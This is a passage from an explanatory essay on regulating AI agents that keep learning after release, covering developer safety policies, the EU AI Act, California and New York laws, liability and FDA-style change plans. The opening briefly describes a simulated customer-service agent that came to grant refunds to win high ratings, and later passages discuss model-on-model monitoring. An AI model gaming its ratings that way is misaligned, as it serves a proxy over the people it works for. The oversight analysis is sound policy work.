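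The other obstacle is that an agent may have several stable patterns of behaviour, which mathematicians call attractors, and a few events could determine which one it settles into. The simulated customer-service agent that began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings may be an example. Testers would need only one bad path in the sandbox to prove that a bad pattern exists, but they couldn't rule one out even after 500 good paths, and an attacker could search for one.

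Nobody knows how common these problems are in real systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to find out, starting with the memory features that products already have, and want developers to build systems that are easier to forecast. A developer could choose learning rules that make slightly different agents converge, pause learning when forecasts start to fail, or stop agents from accumulating experience for longer than forecasts stay reliable. The bank could do something similar now by resetting its agents' notes every quarter, but it would lose whatever they had learned. These measures are voluntary, and a developer that made its agents forget might lose customers to one that didn't.

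### What leading developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis whenever it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed. This comparison suits a system that keeps learning, because small updates would eventually add up to a significant gain over the last analysed model. But it isn't clear whether an overnight change to a model already in use would count as deploying a new one.

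If it didn't, the public might have to wait for the next scheduled report. If an agent's task length doubled every month, it would grow 8-fold in three months and 64-fold in six. The policy also lets a report describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. A model updated every five hours, as on Cursor's cycle, would go through 144 versions in that time.

Anthropic's rule for internal models depends less on a launch. The company promises an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has publicly analysed. This could cover an agent that Anthropic allowed to learn freely on the company's own research, as long as staff noticed the change.

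OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. A model that kept learning after release would already have passed both, so it would be reviewed again only if OpenAI treated the change as a new release or a significantly different deployment.

OpenAI continues to monitor its models after release in most settings. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's new security controls, which include more monitoring of models by other models, add about 20% on average to the computing needed for some parts of training. That figure is for watching models rather than testing them again, but it suggests that constant oversight needn't take a prohibitive amount of computing. The rules may also change. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety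 rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a new risk assessment when a later version of a released model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This suits continual learning better than a rule that applies only at launch, but the company would still have to do some testing to find out whether a new assessment was required.

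### The EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts heavy duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, including those that judge people's creditworthiness. The bank's agents would count if they assessed individual borrowers in the EU, while the wholesaler's accounts agent probably wouldn't. For uses like lending, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. (An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed both dates.)

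A provider must assess a high-risk system before putting it on the market and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Lawmakers explicitly allowed for systems that keep learning, whose changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

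Describing planned changes in advance works for a credit-scoring system that its provider retrains each month on new repayment data. It is much harder for an agent that is valuable because it learns things nobody listed beforehand. The provider could describe the changes so broadly that the description meant little, or so narrowly that it had to reassess the agent whenever the agent learned something important and unexpected.

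The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. These rules have applied since August 2025. They include extra duties for the most powerful models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model of this kind or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. These developers therefore set their own test for a substantial change, though outsiders can read it. With continual learning, there is no natural point at which a change becomes substantial. The Oxford post asks whether a model becomes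 a new version after a million interactions with users, or after ten million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers of the most powerful models. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, so it probably leaves developers similar discretion. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Incident reporting may suit learning systems better than rules about versions because it applies regardless of which version caused the harm, although it starts only after something has gone wrong.

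### Who answers for what an agent learned?

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, points out that laws like these use the amount of computing power used in training as a rough measure of a model's abilities. That measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities through use.

California's law is less vulnerable to this than it first appears, because the total includes later training that the developer carries out. Suppose a model the size of Llama 3 70B learned from 19 trillion tokens a day, Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's output. Its original training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and each day of learning would add

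420 billion × 19 trillion ≈ 8 × 10²⁴.

The model would pass the 10²⁶ threshold in about 12 days. But an agent that learned through notes could keep learning for years without getting closer to the threshold, because writing notes isn't training.

Audits done before release can also become outdated if the model keeps learning. Wilf-Townsend asks what would happen if a model passed an accurate audit, then was deployed at a pharmaceutical company and slowly became better at helping someone build a biological weapon.

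His other main example concerns liability. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and a human insurance agent then uses it in a way that unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but may not know how to detect or prevent it, while the developer, who has the expertise, didn't control what the model learned.

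The EU's AI Act partly addresses learning after release, because a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. But it is unclear whether teaching a system by using it would count as modifying it. If it did, the duties could fall on a business such as a small insurance office that has no way to test a model. Wilf-Townsend also argues that regulating AI companies' conduct instead of their models, as some experts prefer, would become less effective if the important changes happened after release.

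Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, which could mean inspecting individual customers' agents and would raise privacy problems. *CENTRY* (2026) notes that existing research generally treats monitoring a system, estimating its risk and adapting its regulation as separate problems, and it proposes a single statistical framework for such monitoring. Wilf-Townsend also suggests that regulators could control how developers allow their models to change.

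### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does something like this for medical software. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a "predetermined change control plan" that lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI software two years later.

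Suppose a program looks for fractures in X-rays. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it every three months on images from more hospitals. The manufacturer could release the new version only if it found at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of 2,000 images, with no more false alarms than before. The FDA would in effect be approving a range of future versions, and the manufacturer could check whether each new one fell within that range.

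The comparison with AI agents fails in several ways. The X-ray program has one job, and doctors can establish the right answers, whereas no set of test cases covers everything an agent might be asked to do. The manufacturer also knows in advance what it wants the program to learn. The program's main danger is that it will get worse at finding fractures, but an agent could do its job perfectly and still become dangerous by getting better at something else, such as breaking into computer systems.

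Testing is also harder when an agent has many versions. Vokinger and colleagues argued in 2021 (cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues) that medical devices which keep learning should face standardised tests while they learn, and monitoring after approval. That is practical for one program with one purpose, but not for a general-purpose agent that learns separately for each of a million users. No US agency has a general power to approve AI agents before sale either, so a developer that wrote a plan for such testing and monitoring would usually have nobody to submit it to.

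A plan could still work for narrow parts of an agent's job. For example, it might allow the accounts agent to learn new suppliers' invoice formats, but require weekly tests on a fixed set of old invoices and fresh approval before the agent learned to make payments.
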